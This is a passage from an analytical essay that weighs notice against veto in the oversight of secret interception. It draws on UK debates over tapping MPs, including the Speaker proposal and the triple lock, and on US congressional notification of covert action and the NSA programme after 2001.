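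Buckland's reply applies more strongly to the committee's proposal than to notice alone. A judge would decide, but the Speaker would have to choose whether to appear. If the Speaker stayed away, ministers might later claim that the Speaker had seen no objection.

George Howarth, a Labour MP, argued that a prime minister would decide only after taking legal and security advice, and that the Speaker would need the same advice to form a view. A Speaker who was only notified would need much less. But telling the Speaker less also leaves the minister with less to explain, and Davis expected the need to explain to discourage bad interceptions. A letter giving only the MP's name and a date would avoid the problem Howarth raised, but it would put very little pressure on the minister. The minister John Hayes objected more broadly that Leigh's plan would draw the Speaker into national security, which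 Speakers had not historically dealt with. That objection applies to any version in which the Speaker learns about the interception, including one that only notifies the Speaker.

### Dealing with an MP while knowing

Lord Beith was more sympathetic to the committee than the ministers were, and said he was attracted by the intention of involving the Speaker, but his objection is harder to answer. Supporters pointed to the Damian Green case, after which it was thought that the police should consult the Speaker before executing a search warrant on parliamentary premises. Beith observed that everyone soon learns of a search, while an interception may stay secret for a long time. Throughout that time, the Speaker would have to call the MP in debates and otherwise deal with them normally.

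Knowing about a tap could put the Speaker in an awkward position. Suppose the Speaker learns in January that the security service is tapping an MP called Hall. In February, Hall asks permission to put an urgent question to the Home Secretary about the security service. The Speaker would usually refuse such a question, but now wonders whether refusing would look like part of a plot if the tap became public. In March, Hall phones to discuss a private matter about a colleague. The Speaker knows that someone may be recording the call but can't say so. In April, Hall comes to the Speaker's office and asks in confidence whether MPs can still trust their phones. An honest answer would reveal the tap and an evasive one might make Hall suspicious, so the Speaker may have to lie.

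The damage wouldn't be limited to Hall. Once MPs knew that the Speaker received such notices, any of them might wonder whether a notice was the reason for a cool greeting or a refusal to call them in a debate, even if the Speaker had never received one about anyone. Every MP has to believe that the Speaker treats them fairly, and that is difficult when the Speaker may be hiding something about them.

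One reply is that the prime minister would face the same difficulty, since under the bill he or she had to approve a warrant against an MP and might face that MP across the chamber the following Wednesday. But MPs don't expect the prime minister to be impartial towards them, as they do the Speaker. France is a closer comparison, because the presidents of its parliamentary chambers can be put in the Speaker's position. The French example shows that a legislature can accept the arrangement, but not how well the presidents cope with it.

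Withholding a veto makes the burden worse, because a Speaker who is only notified would have to keep the secret and could do nothing useful about it. A Speaker with a right to be heard would have the same secret to keep, but could at least put objections to a judge before returning to the chamber and behaving normally.

### Telling someone else, or telling the Speaker later

Beith's objection applies only to telling the Speaker while the interception is under way. Ministers could write to the Speaker once it had ended. The Speaker would then have no secret to keep while dealing with an MP who was being tapped, although it might be hard to forget the tap afterwards. Ministers would still know that they would eventually have to explain it. But a later letter would rule out the hearing that the committee wanted, and ministers who kept renewing a tap might never have to write, so there would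 have to be a deadline.

The other solution is to tell somebody who has no dealings with MPs. Leigh mentioned the Clerk of the House and the other parliamentary clerks, whom he praised for their long memory of how the House works. They don't choose who speaks in debates, but they see MPs every day and would have some of the same trouble. A retired judge would have less, and a dedicated office like Queensland's Public Interest Monitor would have the least, since its staff would have no other business with the target. Such an office would also avoid a problem in Leigh's amendment. Because the Speaker is an MP, a minister who wanted to intercept the Speaker's communications would apparently have had to consult the Speaker.

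The Judicial Commissioners would not need to be told, because they review the warrants. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Oral evidence* (2016), Iain Cameron, a law professor at Uppsala University, criticised the bill for involving the same body in both authorisation and oversight, so that it would to some extent oversee itself. Michael Drury, a former legal director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, disagreed and thought the bill kept the roles clear. Cameron's example of a better arrangement was Sweden, where the oversight body has online access to the database of information that the country's signals intelligence agency decides to keep. If a name in the database looks odd, the body can ask why it is there and trace it back to the original authorisation. Cameron was discussing bulk interception, but an office with that kind of access could also check for warrants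 against MPs without relying on ministers to notify it.

Notifying an office instead of the Speaker would have two drawbacks. Davis's argument depends on ministers finding the approach uncomfortable, and a minister who sends a form to the same office every week will probably get used to it. An official would also have less reason than the Speaker to defend Parliament's independence. At the time of the *Klass* judgment, Germany addressed the second problem by having the parliamentary board appoint the members of the G 10 Commission. The Commons could have appointed its own monitor in much the same way. That would have kept the link with Parliament without involving the Speaker, and it seems a better design than either British proposal.

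### Leaks

The risk that someone warns the target, deliberately or by accident, depends more on who knows about the interception than on how many people do. A warrant against an MP already involves ministers, a Judicial Commissioner, officials and the staff who listen. As an illustration, if twenty people knew and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. Adding a twenty-first person with the same chance of leaking would raise it to about 19 per cent. If that person were instead a close friend of the target, with a 25 per cent chance of leaking, it would rise to nearly 39 per cent.

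Notifying the Speaker is riskier than notifying a dedicated monitor would be. The Speaker works among MPs, may like the one being monitored, and could give something away by being awkward on the telephone. An office with security clearance and no ties to Parliament's daily business would be closer to the 1 per cent. The law can also make disclosure a crime, as Belgium does for the professional bodies it notifies. Leaks also happen without notification. The suspected warning to Nicolas Sarkozy came in a case where the law did not require anyone to inform the bar.

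### False comfort

Notice may also do harm by reassuring people who ought to be worried. The Wilson doctrine is a British example. Successive governments confirmed that it remained in force, but when Baroness Jones and Lucas went to the tribunal, they learned that it covered only interceptions aimed at parliamentarians. It didn't apply if the authorities recorded an MP while listening to somebody else, and Baroness Jones told the Lords that it had proved "fairly worthless".

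The European Court of Human Rights found something similar in Russia's procedure for urgent cases. The police could intercept without a court's permission for up to 48 hours but had to inform a judge within 24 hours. The judge could refuse to extend the interception beyond 48 hours, but had no power to decide whether the case had really been urgent or whether the police should destroy what they had already recorded. A citizen who read that a judge was told of every urgent interception might have felt safer than was justified.

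But consent can mislead people in the same way. Russian judges could refuse an ordinary request, but in the district courts whose practice Zakharov documented, they never asked for supporting material. They turned requests down only for formal defects or because the law didn't allow interception for the offence. In a separate opinion in the same case, Judge Dedov pointed out that the court had earlier found the German and British safeguards effective, and that both countries had since had major surveillance scandals.

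So a veto does not prevent false comfort. It matters more whether the overseer can see the relevant documents, and whether the notice adds to other checks or replaces them. The Joint Committee wanted the Speaker's role in addition to the commissioner's review, so it would not have replaced review by a judge. Ministers might still have used the Speaker's knowledge to reassure the House, and the Speaker, sworn to secrecy, could not have contradicted them.

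It would help if a monitor for Parliament published the number of notices it received, because MPs could then ask why ministers had suddenly sent more. The Strasbourg court criticised Russia because its prosecutors' reports were confidential and contained only general statistics, and it contrasted them with the public reports of Britain's interception commissioner. But with so few potential targets, even a small number might alert an MP who had something to hide, so the monitor would have to publish its figures late or combine several years in one total.

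## Why withhold the veto, and when that is a mistake

An overseer who is notified but has no veto may be certain that an interception is wrong and still be unable to prevent it. Defenders of this arrangement argue that the operator should answer for its own decisions, and that a refusal, or even a delay, can ruin an operation that ought to go ahead. They also argue that because a veto is valuable, people will try to control whoever holds it, and that the holder may be unreachable when the operator needs an answer or may have a personal stake in the decision.

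None of these claims holds for every veto. In Britain, both a judge and the Prime Minister must approve a warrant to intercept an MP's communications, and the claims are much stronger arguments against the Prime Minister's veto than against the judge's.

### Answering for the decision

If a judge can refuse a warrant, a minister who approved a bad interception can tell MPs that a judge agreed to it. If the judge refused a wiretap and the police then failed to stop a bombing, the minister can blame the judge. A minister who only has to notify someone has neither excuse. John Hayes, the security minister who took the 2016 bill through the Commons, acknowledged this view in the June 2016 debate that Parallel Parliament reproduces. He said some critics wanted politicians to decide because politicians are accountable to the people.

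But MPs can't question a minister about a tap they have never heard of, and the law may forbid the overseer to tell them. A veto also doesn't free the minister from responsibility. A judge who can only refuse cannot start an interception, so a minister wanted every one that goes ahead.

How far the judge shares responsibility depends on what the judge must decide. Keir Starmer, who led for Labour on the bill, described a disagreement over whether Judicial Commissioners should take each decision afresh or only review it. A light review mostly checks whether the minister followed the proper steps. The government settled on a stricter review, which also examines the substance of the decision, and Hayes said that the commissioner would see the same information as the minister. Starmer noted that the commissioner would not receive the minister's reasons, which would make the review harder. The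 minister still makes the decision, but the judge can block it if it fails the review.

Ministers still used the argument seven years later. In December 2023, peers proposed that the commissioners should tell MPs about an interception once it was over, unless this would damage a continuing investigation. The Home Office minister Lord Sharpe replied that this would give the commissioners "an operational decision-making power", as quoted by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2024). The objection was odd because the commissioners could already refuse the warrant.

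### Delay and refusal

In the January 2024 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), Baroness Manningham-Buller, a former head of MI5, told the Lords that emergency warrants nearly always come up at night or at weekends, when the opportunity is brief and someone's life may depend on acting quickly. The office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners, is closed at weekends.

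British law deals with this by letting the agency start first and ask the judge afterwards. Manningham-Buller said the limit is three days for an intercepted call or a hidden microphone. If the judge then refuses, the agency destroys the material. She admitted that the officers will remember what they read, though they cannot use it. This veto is weaker than one that comes first, because an improper interception can run for a few days before anyone stops it. But it avoids most of the harm of waiting, and if the problem is a closed office, paying for weekend staff seems better than doing without a judge.

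An emergency procedure doesn't prevent wrong refusals. If a judge misreads the evidence and refuses a tap on a real bomber, the agency loses the operation however quickly the judge answers. An appeal to a second judge helps, but the second judge may make the same mistake. The risk of wrong refusals is probably the best reason for withholding a veto, because it exists even when the judge is honest and available.

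The argument about speed is much weaker against notice than against a veto, but governments use it against both. Lord West, a member of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, wanted the agencies to send the Investigatory Powers Commissioner a one-line email whenever they added a bulk personal dataset to a category that a judge had already approved. These datasets hold information mostly about people of no interest to the agencies, and the approved category would cover less sensitive ones. By West's account, the government mainly objected that the emails would be too onerous and would make the agencies less agile. But an agency that doesn't have to wait for a reply loses only the time it takes to write the email.

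A similar dispute arose over internet connection records, which show the online services a device has connected to but not what the user read or wrote there. In March 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [Lords] (Second sitting) Debate* (2024), the Labour MP Kevan Jones wanted a judge to approve each use of a new, broader power to search these records. Tom Tugendhat, the security minister, replied that officers sometimes had to act quickly, and that the Commissioner could inspect any request later and would do so within 12 months. Jones compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack and suggested that the agencies could at least report each use to the Commissioner. Hayes, by then a backbencher, proposed a thorough review in the Commissioner's annual report instead, and Tugendhat supported the general idea of updates from the Commissioner.

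### Control of the veto

If a company must write to an overseer about its secret monitoring but the overseer can't stop it, the company gains little from having a friend in that job. If the overseer has a veto, the company will want someone who always approves the monitoring, and anyone who fears being monitored will want someone who always blocks it.

MPs argued in 2016 over who should choose the Judicial Commissioners. The bill let the Prime Minister appoint them after consulting senior judges. Some amendments would have made the Prime Minister follow the recommendation of the relevant chief justice or of an independent appointments body. Another would have required the Intelligence and Security Committee's agreement to the choice of Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Hayes answered that the Prime Minister is ultimately responsible for national security. Starmer wanted the stricter rule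 but thought it highly unlikely that a Prime Minister would ignore a chief justice's advice.

Under the Act, commissioners serve for three years and can be reappointed, so one who wants a second term may prefer not to become known for refusing warrants. But the Prime Minister cannot usually dismiss a commissioner unless both Houses of Parliament vote for it.

An overseer without a veto can still be biased. One who is loyal to the operator will file the notices and keep quiet, and one who is loyal to the target may leak them. Loyalty to the target is a bigger problem when the overseer has a veto, because they can then block all interception of that person. This is a good reason to withhold the veto from anyone close to likely targets, but a weak reason to withhold it from a judge who has never met them.

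### The Prime Minister's approval

The Prime Minister is close to a great many MPs. An early version of the bill that became the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* only required the Secretary of State to consult the Prime Minister before issuing a warrant to intercept an MP's communications. By the Commons debate of 6 June 2016, the government was proposing to require the Prime Minister's consent instead, and the Act as passed required it. Politicians call this the triple lock because the Secretary of State, a Judicial Commissioner and the Prime Minister must all agree. The Act has a matching rule for hacking into an MP's devices.

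Harriet Harman, who chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, complained in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between John Hayes and Baroness Harman* (2016) that the government had "gone up the wrong tree", because MPs are supposed to hold the Prime Minister to account. A Prime Minister may well stop an overenthusiastic Home Secretary, but is a poor safeguard against an interception that would help the whole government.

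The Act also had no provision for a Prime Minister who was ill. In April 2020 Boris Johnson went into hospital with Covid, and while he was there nobody could give the third approval. Big Brother Watch suspects the agencies may have wanted a warrant at the time, but offers no evidence beyond the later change in the law. Lord Anderson, a senior lawyer who reviewed the Act in 2023, recommended letting a deputy give this approval when the Prime Minister was incapacitated, could not communicate securely or had a conflict of interest.

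Scott's *Spying on Parliamentarians* gives an example of such a conflict. Newspapers reported that the agencies had advised against a peerage for someone Johnson had nominated, and that the appointment went ahead anyway. If the agencies had then wanted to read the new peer's messages while Johnson was in office, they would have needed his approval.

Anderson put a more extreme case to the Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024). If the agencies had serious grounds to intercept the Prime Minister's communications, and the Home Secretary and a Judicial Commissioner agreed, the request would then go to the Prime Minister, who could refuse it. Anderson said that Parliament had not designed the triple lock to give the Prime Minister "an effective veto over the interception of his own communications". The Prime Minister wouldn't need to refuse,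 because the request alone would reveal the plan.

The government's bill provided for a deputy only when the Prime Minister was "unavailable". Anderson wanted "unable", which would have covered conflicts of interest. Lord Sharpe objected that someone else would then have to judge whether the Prime Minister had a conflict, which would go against the Prime Minister's constitutional position. He added that availability, unlike a conflict of interest, is a yes-or-no matter.

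His objection has some force for friendships and party quarrels, but not for the case that worried Anderson most. Whether a warrant covers the Prime Minister's own communications is a matter of fact, like whether the Prime Minister is in hospital. Parliament could have required those warrants to go to a deputy automatically, without anyone judging the Prime Minister's motives. When Anderson asked whether the government thought the Prime Minister should have this veto, Sharpe replied that the bill was not meant to deal with conflicts of interest.

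The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* therefore solved only part of the problem. A deputy may now give the approval if the decision is urgent and the Prime Minister is incapacitated or cannot reach secure communications. The Prime Minister may name up to five deputies, who must be Secretaries of State with the necessary "operational awareness". The deputy who gives the approval cannot be the minister who wants to issue the warrant. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* still had these rules in August 2026, with no exception for conflicts of interest.

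As Scott points out, the Prime Minister doesn't have to name any deputies. If one fell ill before naming any, the agencies would be in the same position as in 2020. Anderson suggested getting around the conflict problem by waiting until the Prime Minister was out of reach of secure communications and then asking a deputy. He didn't think this was a principled answer, and it isn't practical if the Prime Minister stays in London.

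### Only telling the Prime Minister

Lord West accepted that a deputy might sometimes have to decide, but he wanted the Prime Minister to know about it. His first proposal, in UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL]*, would have required the Prime Minister to review the deputy's conclusions afterwards. The minister objected that the deputy would be acting as the Prime Minister, so a power of review would require much wider changes to the bill.

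West then dropped the review and asked only for notice. His new wording, in UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Amendments* (2024), would have required notifying the Prime Minister of the deputy's decision as soon as reasonably practical. He called this "an absolute red line". The government accepted his limits on when a deputy could act and who could be one, but not the duty to notify. Jones and five other MPs proposed that duty again in March, in UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL], As Amended (Amendment Paper)* (2024), and also failed.

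The Prime Minister isn't independent of the government that carries out the interception, so West's proposal was not quite a two-part rule. But it would probably have done no harm in an ordinary case, because the notice would have arrived after the deputy had decided and so caused no delay. A Prime Minister who disagreed could have told the Secretary of State to cancel the warrant, which makes notice to a superior more useful than notice to an outsider with no authority.

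But West's amendment had a flaw. If ministers had used Anderson's workaround to intercept the Prime Minister's communications, it would have required someone to tell the Prime Minister soon afterwards. French law has the same gap when the head of the bar is the target. A duty to notify someone needs a substitute recipient for cases where that person is the target, just as a veto needs a substitute holder.

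### The judge's veto

The judges who approve warrants hold a veto, and they are the main counterexample to the case against one. A minister still has to defend the interception, and an urgent one can begin before a judge reviews it. The judge isn't a member of the government or, usually, an acquaintance of the target. There are several of these judges, so if one is ill or knows the target, another can take the case. The 2024 bill allowed a deputy to perform some of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's functions if the Commissioner was "unable or unavailable". The 2024 Act recognises only two reasons why the Prime Minister might be unable to decide, and a conflict of interest isn't one of them.

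Britain's experience shows that the agencies can still operate when an independent body holds a veto. How many bad operations the judges have stopped is less clear. Big Brother Watch reports that the agencies sought and obtained 177 warrants for bulk personal datasets in 2021, and it mentions no refusals. Like the French commission's small number of unfavourable opinions, this figure doesn't show whether the applications were sound or the judges were lenient.

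A veto also applies only to what the operator submits. The Commissioner's office found that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had kept some bulk datasets "in error and without a warrant". MI6 had not applied for warrants, so no judge had the chance to refuse them. Oversight after the event caught the problem, so a judge's veto doesn't replace notice or inspection.

### When notice was too little

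Harman thought the government had weakened the judicial commissioner's veto by allowing changes to a warrant after the commissioner approved it. Suppose a commissioner approves a warrant to intercept three suspected smugglers, and a week later an official adds a fourth name. This is a major modification, and the government had agreed only that a commissioner would be told about such changes. Harman said it was "not good enough just to tell them" and wanted a proper approval process. She expected the changes only to widen warrants.

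Parliament didn't go as far as she wanted. One version of the *Investigatory Powers Bill* had a clause on notifying modifications to hacking warrants and a separate one on approving urgent modifications. The Act as passed kept notice as the ordinary rule for major changes to interception warrants. That rule has some merit, since investigators often learn the names of a gang's members one at a time, and a commissioner must later approve any renewal of the warrant. But if police add a fourth person to a warrant that named three, they may receive that person's calls for months before the renewal. If a judge had to approve the first three names because those people had a right to privacy, it's difficult to explain why a judge should only be notified of the fourth.

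The other case concerns journalists. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined Britain's earlier law on bulk interception, the large-scale collection of communications for analysts to search later. The court held that a judge or similarly independent body should authorise any search term the agencies know is connected with a journalist before analysts use it. It also held that such a body should decide whether analysts may keep and examine confidential journalistic material they find by accident.

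The 2016 Act, which had replaced the law that the court examined, also fell short of this standard. If the agency kept a communication containing confidential journalistic material after analysts had examined it, the agency only had to inform the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. By then an analyst might already know who had leaked a document to a newspaper, and a severe report from the Commissioner could not restore the source's anonymity.

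In January 2024 the government proposed prior approval for material collected by hacking devices in bulk, and it was making the same change for bulk interception by a separate order. Under the hacking amendment, which became part of the 2024 Act, analysts need the Commissioner's approval before using search terms meant or highly likely to find a journalist's source or confidential material. The Commissioner must be satisfied that the public interest in the information outweighs its confidentiality, and that no less intrusive method would reasonably work. In urgent cases a senior official can approve the search. The Commissioner later reviews that approval and can end it, but anything the analysts have already done remains lawful.

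Under the new rules, an agency that keeps such material after examining it must still notify the Commissioner, who must order its destruction unless the public interest in keeping it is greater. Unlike the old notice, this one leads to a decision by someone with the power to act.

### A comparison in numbers

Whether a veto is worth having depends on how many more bad operations it prevents than notice would, and how many good ones it blocks by mistake. Let q be the share of operations that are improper, A the harm done by each of these, and B the benefit of a proper one. Notice prevents a share d of the improper operations, perhaps because officials don't want to explain them to an outsider. A veto prevents a larger share, v, but wrongly blocks a share e of the proper ones. The veto is better than notice alone when:

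qA(v − d) > (1 − q)Be

The left side is the extra harm that the veto prevents per operation, and the right side is the benefit it loses.

In an example with invented numbers, one in ten of 1,000 operations is improper (q = 0.1), so 100 are improper and 900 are proper. Notice prevents 40 of the improper ones (d = 0.4) and a veto prevents 80 (v = 0.8). The veto also blocks 90 of the proper ones (e = 0.1), each of which would have brought 10 units of benefit (B = 10). The veto therefore prevents 40 more improper operations than notice does, but loses 900 units of benefit. This is worthwhile only if each of those 40 would have done more than 22.5 units of harm, or 2.25 times the benefit of a proper operation.

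The threshold moves a long way if the numbers change:

| What changes | New values | A must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 22.5 |
| The judge makes fewer wrong refusals | e = 0.02 | 4.5 |
| Notice comes too late to prevent anything | d = 0 | 11.25 |
| Notice works better | d = 0.7 | 90 |
| The holder refuses everything | v = 1, e = 1 | 150 |
| Few operations are improper | q = 0.01 | 247.5 |

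If a Prime Minister refused every request to intercept the Prime Minister, the case would fall in the row with a threshold of 150. The old rule on journalists was close to the row where notice comes too late, and exposing a source may also do unusually great harm. If the operator has chosen a judge who stops no more improper operations than notice would, v equals d, and no amount of harm makes the veto worthwhile.

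The model treats every improper operation as equally harmful, but a tap on the leader of the opposition before an election could do more damage than hundreds of taps on minor suspects. One remedy is to apply the formula separately to different kinds of target. British law does something similar by adding protections for MPs and journalists.

The formula also holds q fixed, although officials who expect a judge to refuse may propose fewer improper operations. They may also give up on proper operations that would be hard to justify in writing, or avoid the procedure altogether. The formula leaves out the harm from delay before the judge approves an operation, the risk of leaks, and the rights to be heard and to contest, which are stronger than notice but weaker than a veto. It also assumes everyone agrees on which operations are improper, but that is often what the operator and the overseer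 are arguing about.

The hardest numbers to find would be d and v. A refused warrant leaves a record, but a minister who drops a plan rather than explain it to a judge or write to an overseer about it may leave none.

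## What informed overseers could do: the record in the United States

Since 1980, American law has required the President to tell members of Congress about the government's most sensitive secret operations, without giving Congress members the power to block them. Critics of this kind of arrangement say that an overseer who can only listen is powerless, and becomes complicit by keeping quiet.

Much of the American evidence concerns covert action rather than covert interception. A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role, for example by secretly arming a rebel group. Two congressional committees, one in the House and one in the Senate, oversee both covert action and covert interception, and they have similar powers over each.

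### The duty to tell Congress

Suppose the President wants the CIA to arm rebels in another country. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires him to determine, in a written document called a finding, that the operation is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the operation and disclose whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will help. It cannot authorise anything that breaks American law or that the CIA has already done. In an emergency the President may decide first, but he must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. He must ordinarily report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation starts.

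The CIA can still send the weapons even if the committees all think the plan is a mistake. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015), the committees' approval is not a "condition precedent" to starting an operation. Senator Howard Baker pushed for this clause in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The law that added it also cut the number of committees receiving reports of CIA covert action from as many as eight to two.

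The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later defended its own lack of a veto. In its report on a bill to tighten the rules, *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), the committee wrote that it wanted "only an effective voice in the process" and accepted that a President could go ahead even if every member disapproved. It argued that it should have a voice because a President who plans a covert action with a few advisers does not expect to defend the decision in public, as a President who sends troops abroad does. Telling a committee replaces a small part of the missing public debate.

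### Eight people instead of two committees

President Jimmy Carter didn't tell the committees in advance about the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, because he feared a leak. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought this showed distrust. He suggested that future Presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress adopted a version of his idea later that year.

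The President may report a finding to eight members of Congress instead of the full committees if he determines that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests make it essential. The Gang of Eight, as they are commonly known, are the chair and senior minority member of each committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

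The President can also start an operation without telling even these eight, but he must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and give his reasons for the delay. In 1991 the members of Congress who settled the final text took this phrase to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that deadline but might claim a constitutional right to wait longer. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if the President withheld notice for more than a few days.

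A 2010 law tightened the rules for briefing only the eight leaders. The President must now give written reasons for leaving out the rest of the committees. Within 180 days he must either let all their members see the finding or send the eight leaders a new statement of why access has to stay limited. He can renew that statement indefinitely, but the White House has to justify the restriction again about twice a year.

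The President must also tell the remaining committee members that the eight have received a finding, and describe it in general terms. In Pozen's terms, this turns a deep secret into a shallow one, because the other members know there is something to ask about.

The House committee had wanted to go further. Congress had no veto over covert action, but the committee's 2009 bill would have let the committees themselves decide when to limit a briefing. The White House objected strongly and suggested that the President would veto the bill (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). The House then accepted the Senate's milder changes.

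### What they can do without a veto

If the senior minority member of the Senate committee learns about the plan to arm rebels and expects the weapons to reach a militia that murders civilians, she can object privately to the President. To have much chance of success, she needs to hear before the weapons leave and understand the plan well enough to identify the problem, and the President needs a reason to care what she thinks. Some observers cited by the Congressional Research Service believe an administration would think carefully before proceeding without the leaders' agreement, but how carefully probably depends on what she could do next.

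An informed overseer could try to cut off the money. The CIA generally pays for the start of a covert action from a reserve that Congress has already filled, so she can't prevent the first shipment this way. But the agency usually has to ask Congress to refill the reserve each year, and the U.S. Code forbids agencies to fund an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied money. This works best against a long and expensive operation, because the CIA can pay for a single cheap shipment before Congress votes.

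Congress could also ban the operation by law. That takes a majority in both houses and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. A public bill against arming one particular group would also reveal what the CIA was doing, so the sponsors might have to write a much broader ban and persuade colleagues to support it without explaining why it had become urgent.

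Both courses require her to tell colleagues. A single senator cannot cut off funds, and the others are unlikely to vote against an operation they do not know about. Members who receive restricted briefings have often acted as if they could not discuss them even within the committee, but the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) found no statute that stops committee leaders from sharing such information with committee members. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* calls the supposed bar more a convention than a binding rule, and reports that leaders have sometimes told their full committees.

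The sponsors of the 1980 law meant the eight leaders to decide when the committees should be told. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, expected the committees to write procedures for this, but their published rules don't appear to contain any. Without an agreed procedure, a senator who shares what she has heard may look like a leaker, and the White House may tell her less next time. A rule written before any dispute would give her some protection.

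### The thin record of successful objections

Few public examples show that a private objection changed an operation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence claimed in the early 1980s that the government had modified some covert action programmes in response to the committee's views, but didn't name them. Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House committee, said in 2009 that he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed. He called it "nuts" for members to claim they could do nothing. The Congressional Research Service repeats his story without identifying the policy. Both claims are weak evidence, though not worthless, because they come from people defending the system they worked in.

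The best-documented case of Congress restraining a covert action is the CIA's support in the early 1980s for the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. The Senate committee required the administration to issue a new finding, and in 1983 Congress limited spending on the programme to $24 million for the following fiscal year, which restricted the operation but did not end it.

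In early 1984 a dispute broke out over the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The administration had reported the overall programme, but the committee also wanted advance notice of important steps within it. In June the CIA's director, William Casey, signed an agreement to provide this. Using the dispute to get better notice was a real achievement for an overseer without a veto, but the agreement came after the mines had been laid.

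The agreement didn't prevent the Iran-Contra affair. Officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to the contras, despite Congress's limits on aid to them. The President kept the Iran operation secret from the committees and congressional leaders for nearly a year. Members of Congress couldn't object to arms sales they didn't know about, and cutting an operation's budget works only if the operator has no other source of money.

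The scarcity of evidence that informed overseers succeeded doesn't show that they failed, because successes may go unrecorded. If a senator talks a President out of a bad plan, there may be no record of it, just as there may be none when a British minister drops a plan rather than explain it.

### The surveillance programme after 2001

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush allowed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to intercept international communications inside the United States without a court order. There had to be a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The programme also included other activities that the government kept secret for longer. According to the *Unclassified Report on the Presidents Surveillance Program 2009* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general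 (internal watchdogs) of five agencies, Bush renewed his authorisation about every 45 days. He recorded that he intended to inform members of Congress as soon as he judged that national defence allowed it.

On 25 October 2001, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, gave the first congressional briefing to the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from the House, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate. The NSA counted about 49 briefings for members and their staff by January 2007, when the programme ended. Only 17 of them came before newspapers revealed part of the programme in December 2005. Briefings took place roughly once every three months during the four secret years, or once for every two renewals, and more than twice a month afterwards. The administration seems to have briefed Congress far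 more because of publicity than because of the law.

Officials told even fewer people at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that normally approves surveillance of this kind. Its presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, learned of the programme on 31 January 2002. The Attorney General, John Ashcroft, made clear that he was not seeking the court's approval. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly received a similar briefing in May 2002, when she succeeded Lamberth. The other judges heard nothing officially until January 2006.

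Kollar-Kotelly couldn't end the programme, but her court could refuse applications for the ordinary warrants the government needed, and information from the programme was getting into those applications. She made the Justice Department remove that information and tell her whenever the removal weakened the case for a warrant. In 2004, after learning of changes to the programme, she added another check. These requirements limited the use of what the NSA had collected, but they didn't help the people whose calls the agency had already intercepted.

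The procedure was awkward because so few people were allowed to know the reason for it. James Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that prepared the applications, sometimes had to ask his lawyers to change a document without telling them why. Some lawyers had to hand cases to colleagues. Kollar-Kotelly asked the government to brief more judges so that they could share the work, and it refused. Investigators later found no case in which her conditions had prevented the government from getting a warrant. She had used notice to protect her own court, apparently without hindering the operator much.

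### A different legal status from covert action

The eight-leader rule applies to covert actions, which the statute defines to exclude activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Intercepting al-Qaeda's calls to learn its plans would seem to fall outside the rule. For such activities, a separate provision in the U.S. Code requires agencies to keep the full committees informed, with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

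In 2009, Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta, the nominees for director of national intelligence and head of the CIA, both told senators that the surveillance programme was not a covert action, but added that they had not yet seen the classified information. Officials did disagree about the CIA's secret programme to detain and interrogate terrorism suspects. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Blair said this wasn't a covert action either, while Hayden said it had begun as one.

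When the Bush administration briefed only the four committee leaders about the surveillance, it was following a custom. Administrations have long limited briefings on some very sensitive intelligence collection to these four, usually orally and without notes. The Congressional Research Service found no basis for the practice in statute or in the committees' rules, and some critics consider it unlawful. An administration could argue that the "due regard" clause permits it. But if the law entitled the full committees to hear about the programme, the four leaders could have told them without breaching the eight-leader rule, which didn't apply.

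### No notes, no staff, no counsel

Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained to Bush in January 2006 that members who received these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Suppose officials tell a member that a wartime President can lawfully intercept calls without a court order. She may suspect this is wrong but have no lawyer to ask. If they brief her again three months later, she has to compare the new briefing with the first from memory.

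Senator Jay Rockefeller, the vice-chairman of the Senate committee, had raised much the same problem in private. After a briefing in July 2003, he sent a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, without staff or counsel to consult, he could not fully evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices. The programme continued, and he released the letter in December 2005.

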